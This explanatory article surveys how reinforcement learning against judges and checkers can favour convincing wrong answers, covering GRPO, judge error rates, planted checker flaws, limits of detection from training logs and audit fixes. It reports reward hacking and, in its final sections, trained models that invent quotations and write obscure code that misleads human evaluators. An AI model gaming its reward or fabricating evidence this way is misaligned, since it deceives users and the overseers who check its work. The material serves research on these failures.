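# How training against human or model judges can select convincing rather than correct outputs

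## Judges, checkers and what training rewards

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It produces an answer by drawing tokens from those probabilities one after another, so repeating a question usually produces a different answer. Developers first fit the network to a very large body of text and then adjust it in a stage called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this stage into tuning on example answers, tuning on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

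In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires no examples of good answers. A judge is a person or model that scores an answer by reading it, while a checker is a program that scores it by a fixed procedure, such as comparing a number with an answer key. A judge can approve an answer because it is correct or because it looks correct, and training reinforces the answer in either case.

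### The training loop

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of training into four steps. The policy samples several answers to the same question, and a judge or checker scores each one. The training program compares each score with the group's average, then updates the policy to make answers that scored above average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

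Comparison within the group is the distinctive part of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. Each answer receives a number called its advantage:

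advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy generates eight answers to one question and the judge accepts two. Accepted answers score 1 and the rest score 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each accepted answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each rejected answer gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The update then raises the probability of every token in the two accepted answers, with weight 1.73, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other six, with weight 0.58.

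Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the general rule for accept-or-reject scores. If a share p of the group passes, each accepted answer gets an advantage of +√((1−p)/p) and each rejected one gets −√(p/(1−p)). Rare successes get a strong push, and when six of eight answers pass, each of the two failures gets a larger correction than each success. If the judge accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Clipping keeps single updates small by removing the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, set the limits at 20 per cent down and 30 per cent up.

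This arithmetic doesn't take correctness into account, so a wrong answer among the two accepted ones still gets +1.73, and a correct answer among the six rejected ones gets −0.58. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including mistakes, though some mistakes grow much more than others, depending on whether the policy can learn to trigger them. The loop can also reweight only answers that the policy already produces at least occasionally. As Rad and colleagues point out, a correct solution that never appears in the samples therefore cannot gain probability, however good the scorer is.

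### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

Thousands of such updates can carry the policy a long way from the model it began as. An early application to language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), held the policy back by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

penalized reward = reward − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

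The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another, and β sets how heavily drift is penalized. If β is 0.1 and acceptance earns a reward of 1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start incurs a penalty of 0.23, which leaves most of the gain. An answer that has become ten thousand times as likely incurs a penalty of 0.92, which removes nearly all of it.

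OpenAI's researchers used the same penalty when training InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model" (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The penalty depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, not on whether its answers are correct, so it discourages a shift towards right answers as strongly as an equally large shift towards wrong answers that please the judge.

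Many developers have since weakened the penalty or left it out. DeepSeekMath used a coefficient of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) later used 0.001 for a reasoning model and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of their main runs because they had not seen it improve performance, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) reports that many implementations also omit it.

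### Where the score comes from

The most direct source of a training reward is a person. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. They agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, so even their preferences are a somewhat inconsistent target.

People are too slow to score every sample, so OpenAI trained a reward model to imitate the contractors' rankings. The reward model is a language model altered to output a single number as the score for each answer. The first answer's score minus the second's is the predicted log-odds that a rater would prefer the first. An answer that scores 1 point higher than another therefore has a predicted 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The reward model then scores large numbers of answers that no person has read.

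A developer can skip the imitation step and prompt a language model to act as judge. Liu and colleagues had their judge score each answer with a whole number from 0 to 9. Developers often combine the two methods. The helpfulness reward model for DeepSeek-R1 learned from 66,000 pairs of answers with preference labels from another model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek queried DeepSeek-V3 four times per pair and randomized the order of the answers, because the model's preference could depend on which answer came first.

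A rubric gives the judge a list of weighted criteria to mark as met or unmet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which each question has its own list and negative weights mark faults to avoid. For example, a medical question might have three criteria: the answer names the likely drug interaction (+5), advises when to see a doctor (+3), and recommends an unneeded antibiotic (−2). An answer that names the interaction, omits the advice and leaves out the antibiotic earns 5 + 0 + 2 out of a possible 10, a reward of 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) distinguishes this explicit addition from an implicit variant, in which the judge sees the whole list and returns one overall score. In both variants, a language model still has to judge whether the answer meets the criteria.

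Checkers apply a fixed test to an output instead of reading and judging it. For mathematics, DeepSeek required the model being trained to put its final answer in a marked box, and a program compared that answer with the known solution. For competition programming, DeepSeek used a compiler to test the model's code against prepared cases. A formal proof checker such as Lean goes further and verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language.

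Verification is exact when it accepts every answer that is correct by the stated criterion and rejects all others. Few checkers are exact. A string comparison may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", and a test suite accepts a wrong program if it omits the inputs on which the program fails. Lean comes closest, but Gupta and Joshi caution that it certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem.

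### Why anyone trains on a judge

DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they were prone to reward hacking, in which the training reward rises while the intended quality stalls or falls. It had to use them for general requests. Its researchers concluded that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning.

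Much of what people want from a language model falls on the writing side of that line. No program can establish that an essay is good. Whether advice about a career or an illness was right may become clear only months later, if ever. A research argument outside formal mathematics rests on judgments about evidence that nobody can state in a proof language. Tests can check software, but only on the inputs that someone thought to try, and a reviewer mostly has to judge whether a design is secure, readable, or easy to change next year.

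Judges are also useful where an answer key exists, because a language model can match answers that are worded differently but mean the same thing. Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer in mathematics, but they reject correct ones written in an unexpected form. According to Gupta and Joshi, the checkers accept 86 to 93 per cent of correct mathematical answers on average, but only 35 to 58 per cent of correct answers to general science questions, where the same fact can be worded in many ways.

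### Correctness, verdict and training reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities that are easily lumped together as "the reward": whether the output is correct, what a human judge decides about it, and the cheaper automatic score that replaces the human decision during training.

The programming experiment measured correctness, human judgment and training reward separately. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average. The human judges were computing and engineering students, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot study, they had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple, so the training reward imitated them by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest supplied tests. This reward predicted the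 human verdicts better than true correctness did, correlating with them at 0.59 compared with 0.49. The correlation between two humans' verdicts was 0.63.

Training uses an automated stand-in for human judges because it produces too many answers for people to grade. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in the R1 project, trained for 10,400 steps with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers. At three minutes per answer, a person would need about 266,000 hours to grade them all, compared with 150 hours for the whole human study by Wen and colleagues.

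When a language model judges every sample directly, its verdict is the training reward, so nothing in the training run can reveal an error in that verdict. To detect such errors, researchers add a reference score, which they trust more and use only to evaluate the results of training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained against one model judge and evaluated with a panel of three stronger ones, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Liu and colleagues trained small judges to imitate a larger "gold-standard" model, trained policies against the small judges, and evaluated the results with the large one. The references in both studies are still model judges. The members of the three-model panel scored between 79 and 81 on a 100-point measure of agreement with human graders (macro-F1), which Mahmoud and colleagues place in the range of agreement between human graders.

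### Counting a judge's errors

Suppose a policy answers 100 questions, 40 of them correctly, and a judge reads all the answers.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The 12 wrong answers that the judge accepts are false positives, or accepted errors. The false-positive rate is their share of all wrong answers, 12/60 or 20 per cent. The 4 correct answers that the judge rejects are false negatives, and the false-negative rate is 4/40 or 10 per cent. Papers do not always use the same denominator. The accepted errors in the table above are also 25 per cent of accepted answers and 12 per cent of all answers. Mahmoud and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, marking medical rubrics, had 10.3 per cent false positives and 6.8 per cent false negatives relative to the panel. Those figures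 and the 82.9 per cent agreement they list beside them add up to 100, so they are shares of all verdicts, and the false-positive rate as defined here must be higher.

Judges and checkers tend to err in different directions. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a rule-based checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey produced 10.4 per cent false negatives and no false positives. A language model doing the same job produced 16.2 per cent false negatives and 33.6 per cent false positives. Model judges commonly lean towards accepting answers, but not all do.

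Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes the link between approval and correctness as an identity:

approval = correctness × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − correctness) × false-positive rate

For the table, this gives 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.48. The approval rate generally differs from the true accuracy unless the judge is perfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a judge that accepts everything gives 100 per cent approval whatever the true accuracy.

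Suppose a policy answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge accepts 36 of the correct answers and 12 of the 60 wrong ones, for an approval rate of 48 per cent. Training then raises approval to 62 per cent. The policy may have improved to 60 correct answers, in which case a judge with unchanged error rates accepts 54 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. Or the policy may still answer only 40 correctly but have more convincing wrong answers, so that the judge accepts 26 of them along with the same 36 correct ones. The training reward is identical in both cases, so the rise in approval doesn't show how much correctness has improved.

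Knowing the judge's error rates in advance does not settle this. A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves the identity for the share of outputs that are correct. With the original error rates, it converts 62 per cent approval into (0.62 − 0.20)/0.70, or 60 per cent correct. That estimate is right in the first case but 20 percentage points too high in the second, because there the false-positive rate rose from 20 to 43 per cent.

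Fiedler found that a judge's error rates can differ widely from one model's answers to another's. He summarizes a judge by Youden's J, which is 1 minus the sum of its two error rates. A perfect judge has a J of 1, a judge whose verdicts carry no information has a J of 0, and the judge in the table has a J of 0.70. When Gemma 4 31B judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions the two values were close, at 0.67 and 0.64. Training also turns the policy into a different model, through thousands of updates that favour whatever the judge accepts, so error rates measured before training may not hold afterwards. Checking whether they do requires a fresh sample of the trained policy's answers, with labels that do not come from the judge.

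## How selection for approval multiplies accepted errors

A judge's false-positive rate can rise during training even if the judge never changes. The rate is an average over the policy's wrong outputs, and training moves probability towards the wrong outputs that the judge accepts most often.

### Three kinds of output

Suppose a judge accepts 95 per cent of correct outputs, 10 per cent of plainly wrong outputs and 80 per cent of convincingly wrong outputs. Training raises approval as far as a KL penalty allows, with β set at 0.1. Rad and colleagues give the exact solution for a penalized update of this kind:

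new share = starting share × exp(acceptance rate / β) / total

Dividing by the total makes the new shares add up to 1. With these acceptance rates, the formula multiplies the share of correct outputs by exp(9.5), or about 13,360, convincingly wrong outputs by exp(8), or about 2,981, and plainly wrong outputs by exp(1), or about 2.7. For a policy that starts with 30 per cent correct, 10 per cent convincingly wrong and 60 per cent plainly wrong outputs, the products are 4,008, 298 and 1.6. Dividing each by their sum gives the first column of the table. The other two columns start from a policy that is rarely correct and from one that is never correct.

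| Per cent, before → after | Often correct | Rarely correct | Never correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 → 93.0 | 2 → 63.8 | 0 → 0 |
| Plainly wrong | 60 → 0.04 | 93 → 0.6 | 95 → 1.7 |
| Convincingly wrong | 10 → 6.9 | 5 → 35.6 | 5 → 98.3 |
| Approval | 42.5 → 93.9 | 15.2 → 89.1 | 13.5 → 78.8 |
| False-positive rate | 20.0 → 79.6 | 13.6 → 78.8 | 13.5 → 78.8 |

A policy can become more correct while its remaining errors become more persuasive. The often-correct policy's correctness triples, and even its convincing errors become somewhat rarer. But almost all its remaining errors are convincing, so the judge accepts about four in five of them, up from one in five at the start.

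The rarely correct policy also improves, from 2 to 64 per cent correct, but its convincing errors grow sevenfold to more than a third of all outputs. If a policy cannot produce a correct output, approval still rises from 13.5 to 78.8 per cent, entirely because convincing errors replace plain ones.

These results differ because correct outputs compete with convincingly wrong ones, and the judge approves the correct ones only 15 percentage points more often. Training multiplies the ratio of correct to convincingly wrong outputs by exp(0.15/0.1), or about 4.5, whatever the starting shares. It multiplies the ratio of convincingly wrong to plainly wrong outputs by exp(0.7/0.1), or about 1,100. A policy that starts with three correct outputs for every convincing error therefore ends with more than thirteen, while one that starts with two for every five convincing errors ends with fewer than two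 per error.

### Why the false-positive rate rises

The rise doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a rule for how the average of any fixed property of the outputs changes in a training step:

change in the average = covariance of weight and property

An output's weight is its new probability divided by its old one. The covariance is positive if outputs with more of the property tend to gain probability. The rule is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average in a population.

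When the property is the judge's acceptance rate and only wrong outputs are counted, the average is the false-positive rate. In the three-output example, the weights increase with acceptance, so the covariance is positive and the false-positive rate rises whenever some wrong outputs convince the judge more often than others. The rate stays constant only if every wrong output has the same chance of acceptance.

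The rule also applies to traits that don't affect the reward. Soubki and colleagues simulated a policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, and attached a trait to some of the answers. The reward depended only on an answer's quality, but the trait still spread when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness, and the suggestions were right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. The covariance closely matched the measured change in the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions. A flaw can therefore spread without any judge favouring it if it tends to occur in answers that earn a high reward.

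### Random errors and exploitable errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if the chance of a mistaken verdict depends only on whether the output is correct. For example, a judge makes random errors if it accepts every wrong output with a 20% probability. A systematic error depends on a feature of the question or output, such as a keyword. It is exploitable if the policy can produce the relevant feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

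Random errors weaken the reward signal without favouring any particular wrong output. On average, a correct output earns a reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong output earns the false-positive rate. The gap between these averages, called Youden's J, is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so only this gap affects the direction of learning.

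In the mathematical model that Rad and colleagues analyse, wrong outputs die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. At zero, the reward doesn't push the policy either way. With a smaller positive J, wrong outputs still die out, but training takes longer. At 0.5, the policy needs roughly twice as many steps as with perfect rewards. When Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs with artificially corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

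Policies can tolerate a lot of this noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, which leaves J at 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent under clean rewards. But J doesn't fully predict whether training will succeed, because Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed only 30 per cent. Gupta and Joshi also note that random errors can lower final accuracy if the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty constrains the policy.

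In the three-output example, the structure of the judge's errors strongly affects the result. If the judge accepted wrong outputs at random, with the same starting false-positive rates as in the table, the often-correct policy would reach 99.9 per cent correctness instead of 93.0, and the rarely correct policy would reach 98.6 per cent instead of 63.8. The starting value of J does not predict this. It is higher for the rarely correct policy (0.81) than for the often-correct one (0.75), even though the rarely correct policy does much worse. Training against the structured errors reduces J to about 0.15 in both cases, because the plainly wrong outputs that the judge usually rejected have almost disappeared.

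J can also change sign during training. Suppose the judge accepts 95 per cent of convincingly wrong outputs but only 80 per cent of correct ones, perhaps because the correct answers are harder to follow. If the policy's outputs start out 30 per cent correct, 60 per cent plainly wrong and 10 per cent convincingly wrong, J is initially 0.58, because most wrong outputs are plainly wrong. Light optimization, with β at 0.25, raises correctness to 58 per cent, but correctness is only 40 per cent with β at 0.1 and 7 per cent with β at 0.04. Approval rises across the same three settings, from 80 to 89 to 94 per cent.

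Researchers found this problem in learned reward models before they studied it in checkers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the loss of intended quality grew with stronger optimization against the reward model.

### Planting errors in an exact checker

Egashira and colleagues tested how exploitable errors affect a real training run by starting with an error-free checker and adding one flaw at a time. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for 500 steps in each condition, then measured the share of correct answers to 500 new questions.

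| Answers wrongly accepted in training | Qwen3-1.7B, per cent correct | OLMo3-7B, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Wrong answers within 10 per cent of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Wrong answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Wrong answers containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

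Accepting half of all wrong answers at random did far less damage than accepting every answer that contained a particular word. When every answer containing "python" was accepted, Qwen ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent before training and 85.6 per cent after training with the exact checker.

The two trigger words had such different effects because training reinforced the way of answering that came with each word. Under the "Certainly" trigger, the models opened with that word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Under the "python" trigger, they wrote something resembling Python code and invented a result as if they had run it, which is a poor way to do arithmetic.

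Accuracy can also level off instead of falling. When the checker accepted approximately correct answers, its false-positive rate approached 100 per cent by about step 50. Nearly every answer in a group then passed, so the models had nothing to learn from.

Egashira and colleagues measured whether a trigger goes with good or bad answers by its conditional advantage. They compute each answer's advantage using the exact checker, then average over the answers that contain the trigger. A positive value means that these answers are better than the rest of their groups. They tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers, with a separate training run for each:

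| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency, per cent | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1 | +0.27 | 68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1 | +0.21 | 72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9 | −0.14 | 89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8 | −0.13 | 2 |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage usually led to collapse. With "reason step by", the model kept repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was rarer, and it dropped out of use before it could do harm. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers. The checker then accepted nearly everything, and accuracy stalled.

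The direction of a mistake can matter more than its frequency. Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of accepted approximations to those on one side of the true value. This made the checker stricter at the start, but the models did worse, probably because the reward pushed them towards consistent over- or underestimates. Making a flaw less reliable improved learning. When the "python" trigger worked only half the time, correct answers passed twice as often as wrong ones containing the word, and the policy stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost normally.

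The experiment isolates cause and effect well, but it covers one arithmetic task with artificial flaws. Gupta and Joshi's survey finds a similar division among naturally occurring errors. Li and colleagues trained policies on mathematics against a model judge, and five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. By contrast, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that natural gaps in programming tests did not increase accepted errors. The survey concludes that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, though 44 of the 46 policy-training studies it covers use a Qwen model.

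### How correctness can fall while reward rises

The three-output formula cannot produce the "python" result. In that formula, correct answers never lose share if the checker accepts all of them, because no other output receives a larger multiplier. Yet Qwen's share of correct answers fell from 20.6 to 0.6 per cent under such a checker. The formula treats each output's probability as if it could be adjusted separately, but a neural network's outputs share parameters, so an update that favours one answer also changes the probability of many others.

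Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training with shared parameters. They model training as continuous gradient ascent on the reward, without sampling noise. They also assume a fixed checker that either accepts or rejects each output and never rejects a correct one. Correct outputs and accepted errors therefore earn the same reward.

Their central quantity is the hacked share, q, which is the proportion of accepted outputs that are wrong. It differs from the false-positive rate, the proportion of wrong outputs that the checker accepts. For the often-correct policy in the three-output example, the false-positive rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent while the hacked share fell from 33 to 6 per cent. If p is the approval rate, then:

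correctness = p × (1 − q)

Correctness gains when approval rises and loses when the hacked share rises. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls at exactly those moments when:

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

Suppose approval is 60 per cent and the hacked share is 30 per cent, so 42 per cent of outputs are correct. If approval then rises by 2 percentage points and the hacked share by 3, the higher approval adds about 1.4 points to correctness (0.7 × 2) and the higher hacked share removes about 1.8 (0.6 × 3). The reward has improved, but correctness has fallen to about 41.5 per cent.

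Whether the hacked share grows depends on three directions in the space of the model's parameters. Let G, H and N be the directions that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs respectively. The log-odds of the hacked share, log(q/(1 − q)), then change at the rate:

p(1 − p) × [(H − G)·(G − N) + q × |H − G|²]

Moya and colleagues call the term (H − G)·(G − N) leakage. It is positive when a change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct outputs. Suppose correct answers are usually tidier than rejected ones, and accepted errors are tidier still. A policy that learns to write tidily then moves towards correct answers, but even further towards accepted errors. Leakage can also be negative, in which case a change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours them over accepted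 errors.

The other term, hack bias, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so training favours them more strongly as they become more common. In the simplest case, there is one output of each kind, each with its own adjustable parameter. If the accepted error is already more probable than the correct output, training increases its relative probability further, even though both earn the same reward.

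A simulation with exact gradients shows how leakage and hack bias oppose each other. All three runs used the same checker and started with approval at 67 per cent and leakage at −1. Hack bias started at four times the hacked share. With an initial hacked share of 10 per cent, the bias was 0.4, so leakage outweighed it and correctness improved. At 30 per cent, the bias was 1.2, just enough to make the hacked share grow, and correctness rose for a while before declining. At 50 per cent, the bias was 2.0 and correctness fell from the start.

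### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot, in general, tell from the training logs whether accepted errors are growing, even if the logs contain every prompt, output, verdict, probability and gradient.

Suppose the checker accepts outputs A and B, but only one of them is correct. The checker returns the same verdicts whichever one it is, so training makes the same updates and produces the same later outputs. The complete records are therefore identical in both cases, and nothing computed from them can show which output is correct.

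By the same reasoning, an alarm based on the record must go off as often in a run where every accepted output is correct as in an otherwise identical run that contains accepted errors. Even if a developer knows that errors exist, no test based on the record is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss at telling whether a particular accepted output is one of them. No method based on the record is guaranteed to remove errors while preserving correct outputs either, because an update that suppresses B removes an error in one situation and a correct answer in the other.

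This limit also applies to the KL penalty, which doesn't depend on correctness. Allowing false negatives doesn't remove the limit, since it only adds more situations that can't be told apart from the record.

The proofs rule out a guarantee that holds whatever the correct answers turn out to be, but some methods of detection may still work on some tasks. For example, a reader can find an invalid step in a proof that the judge accepted by using knowledge of mathematics that the training record doesn't contain. Repeated verdicts might also show that a judge accepts A more often than B, but this helps only if we have independent reason to believe that the judge favours correct outputs.

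### Correcting the policy with audits

Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, which reveal whether selected accepted outputs are really correct. Their method changes each training step as follows:

1. It selects accepted outputs at random for auditing. If the chance of selection is one in four, each error found counts four times, to stand in for the errors that the audit missed.
2. From these errors it estimates the change in parameters that would make accepted errors grow fastest.
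3. It removes any part of that change that would also raise or lower approval.
4. It applies the remainder in reverse, alongside the ordinary update.

The third step, projection, is meant to keep approval growing at its usual rate. Under the theory's assumptions, every approved output is either correct or an accepted error, so any probability the correction takes from errors must go to correct outputs. Moya and colleagues prove that errors fall and correctness rises if the correction is stronger than the reward's pressure towards errors. The proof requires audits that cover all the accepted errors the policy produces, though partial coverage can work if the audited errors point in a similar enough direction.

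The theory describes exact gradients, and Gupta and Joshi note that no theory of exploitable errors yet exists for GRPO. Moya and colleagues therefore tested the method with GRPO on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. For example, if 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 112122 becomes 121221122121. The checker graded only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right but whose earlier digits contained a mistake, so copying the hint earned full reward.

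Before reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 69.5 per cent of the model's answers, and 30.5 per cent were correct. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. Auditing every accepted answer instead raised correctness to 97.2 per cent. Auditing a quarter of them still raised it to 95.2 per cent and reduced the average number of audits per run from 293 to 72.

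Most of the improvement in correctness came from the audit labels, and projection contributed less to the final result than the theory might suggest. Without projection, correctness still reached 98.4 per cent with full auditing and 96.1 per cent with quarter auditing. Projection helped more in the early rounds; after five rounds with full auditing, correctness was 85.0 per cent with it and 65.6 per cent without it.

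Egashira and colleagues found that outside labels can also help when they are used on only some training steps. Using the exact checker once every ten steps repaired most of the damage in the runs that had stalled, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted almost everything, so the useful learning came from the steps with the exact checker.

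Both experiments had perfect labels, because a program could compute the right answer. Moya and colleagues had also fine-tuned their model on examples of copying the hint, so it didn't have to discover the flaw. On tasks that require a judge, an auditor may have to spend much longer on each output than the judge did, and may still make some of the same mistakes. The guarantee doesn't cover systematic errors in the audit labels, or accepted outputs that could never be selected for an audit.

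## Whether training on approval makes people easier to fool

If training favours whatever a judge accepts, people should accept more of a model's wrong answers after training than before. Wen and colleagues tested this by showing human evaluators a model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without telling them which were which, and comparing their verdicts with the correct answers.

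Wen and colleagues were looking for an effect they call U-Sophistry (the U stands for "unintended"), in which a model becomes better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right, although nobody intended it to. Earlier researchers had mostly induced misleading behaviour on purpose, by prompting a model to deceive people, training it on sabotaged code, or writing rewards that were easy to abuse. Those experiments show what a model can do when pushed towards deception, but not whether ordinary training has the same effect. The value of Wen and colleagues' evidence therefore depends largely on whether they trained their models in an ordinary way, which their critics dispute.

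### The experiment with human evaluators

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average roughly 5,000 tokens. Each question had two options, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. A policy based on Llama-2-7B picked one and wrote an argument for it. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. A policy based on DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs for them.

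The researchers trained the question-answering policy in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. They trained the task-specific reward model on 8,525 examples of arguments that people had judged for an earlier study. They trained the general one on 38,716 preferences between pairs of answers on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter prompts and compare two models' replies. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they used passing the two simplest tests as a proxy for human approval.

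People gave all the final verdicts. Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers to reading questions, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-step scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and anything above 50 counted as approval. They earned more money for correct verdicts. The researchers had begun with 45 freelancers and 20 students, but dropped those who blindly agreed with the model, judged carelessly or submitted work that appeared to come from ChatGPT.

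| Before → after training | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs, two-test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, per cent | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| False-positive rate, per cent | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so better answers cannot explain the rise in approval. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

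These figures also show roughly where the extra approval came from. The gap between approval and correctness equals the share of outputs that were wrong but accepted minus the share that were correct but rejected. The evaluators' error rate is the sum of those two shares. If correctness stayed exactly level, accepted errors on the programming task grew by about 14 percentage points while wrongful rejections hardly changed. On the reading questions, accepted errors grew by about 8 points under the general reward and 11 under the task-specific one. Under the task-specific reward, wrongful rejections also grew by about 5 points, so that policy's arguments had made evaluators worse at recognizing both correct and incorrect answers.

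Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The increase therefore can't come from the trained model failing on different questions, where mistakes are harder to spot.

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71 per cent of evaluators under the task-specific reward, 76 per cent under the general reward and 90 per cent of those checking programs. Only ten people checked programs, so the statistical evidence for that last result is relatively weak (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 in each of the other settings).

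### What made wrong answers convincing

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, for example, the original model defended a wrong option with a loose general argument. The trained model defended the same option with apparent quotations full of economic estimates and researchers' names. The evaluator agreed with the trained model, citing the statistics. The trained model was also more consistent, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other.

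The trained programming model's wrong programs often passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, while the original model's typically failed the first. Those tests were not used in training, but rewarding a model for passing simple tests favours programs that work on simple inputs, which people also tend to try.

The wrong programs had also become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full test suite, and the evaluator found the mistake easily because the code was clearly structured. The trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent. The evaluator could not follow its nested loops, so they wrote tests instead and approved the program when all the tests passed.

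To test whether the imperfect rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding only the right option or a program that passed every test. People then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less than before. On the reading questions, evaluators often answered "unsure", because the reward ignored the arguments and so training had not made them persuasive. On the programs, evaluators' confidence became a better guide to correctness.

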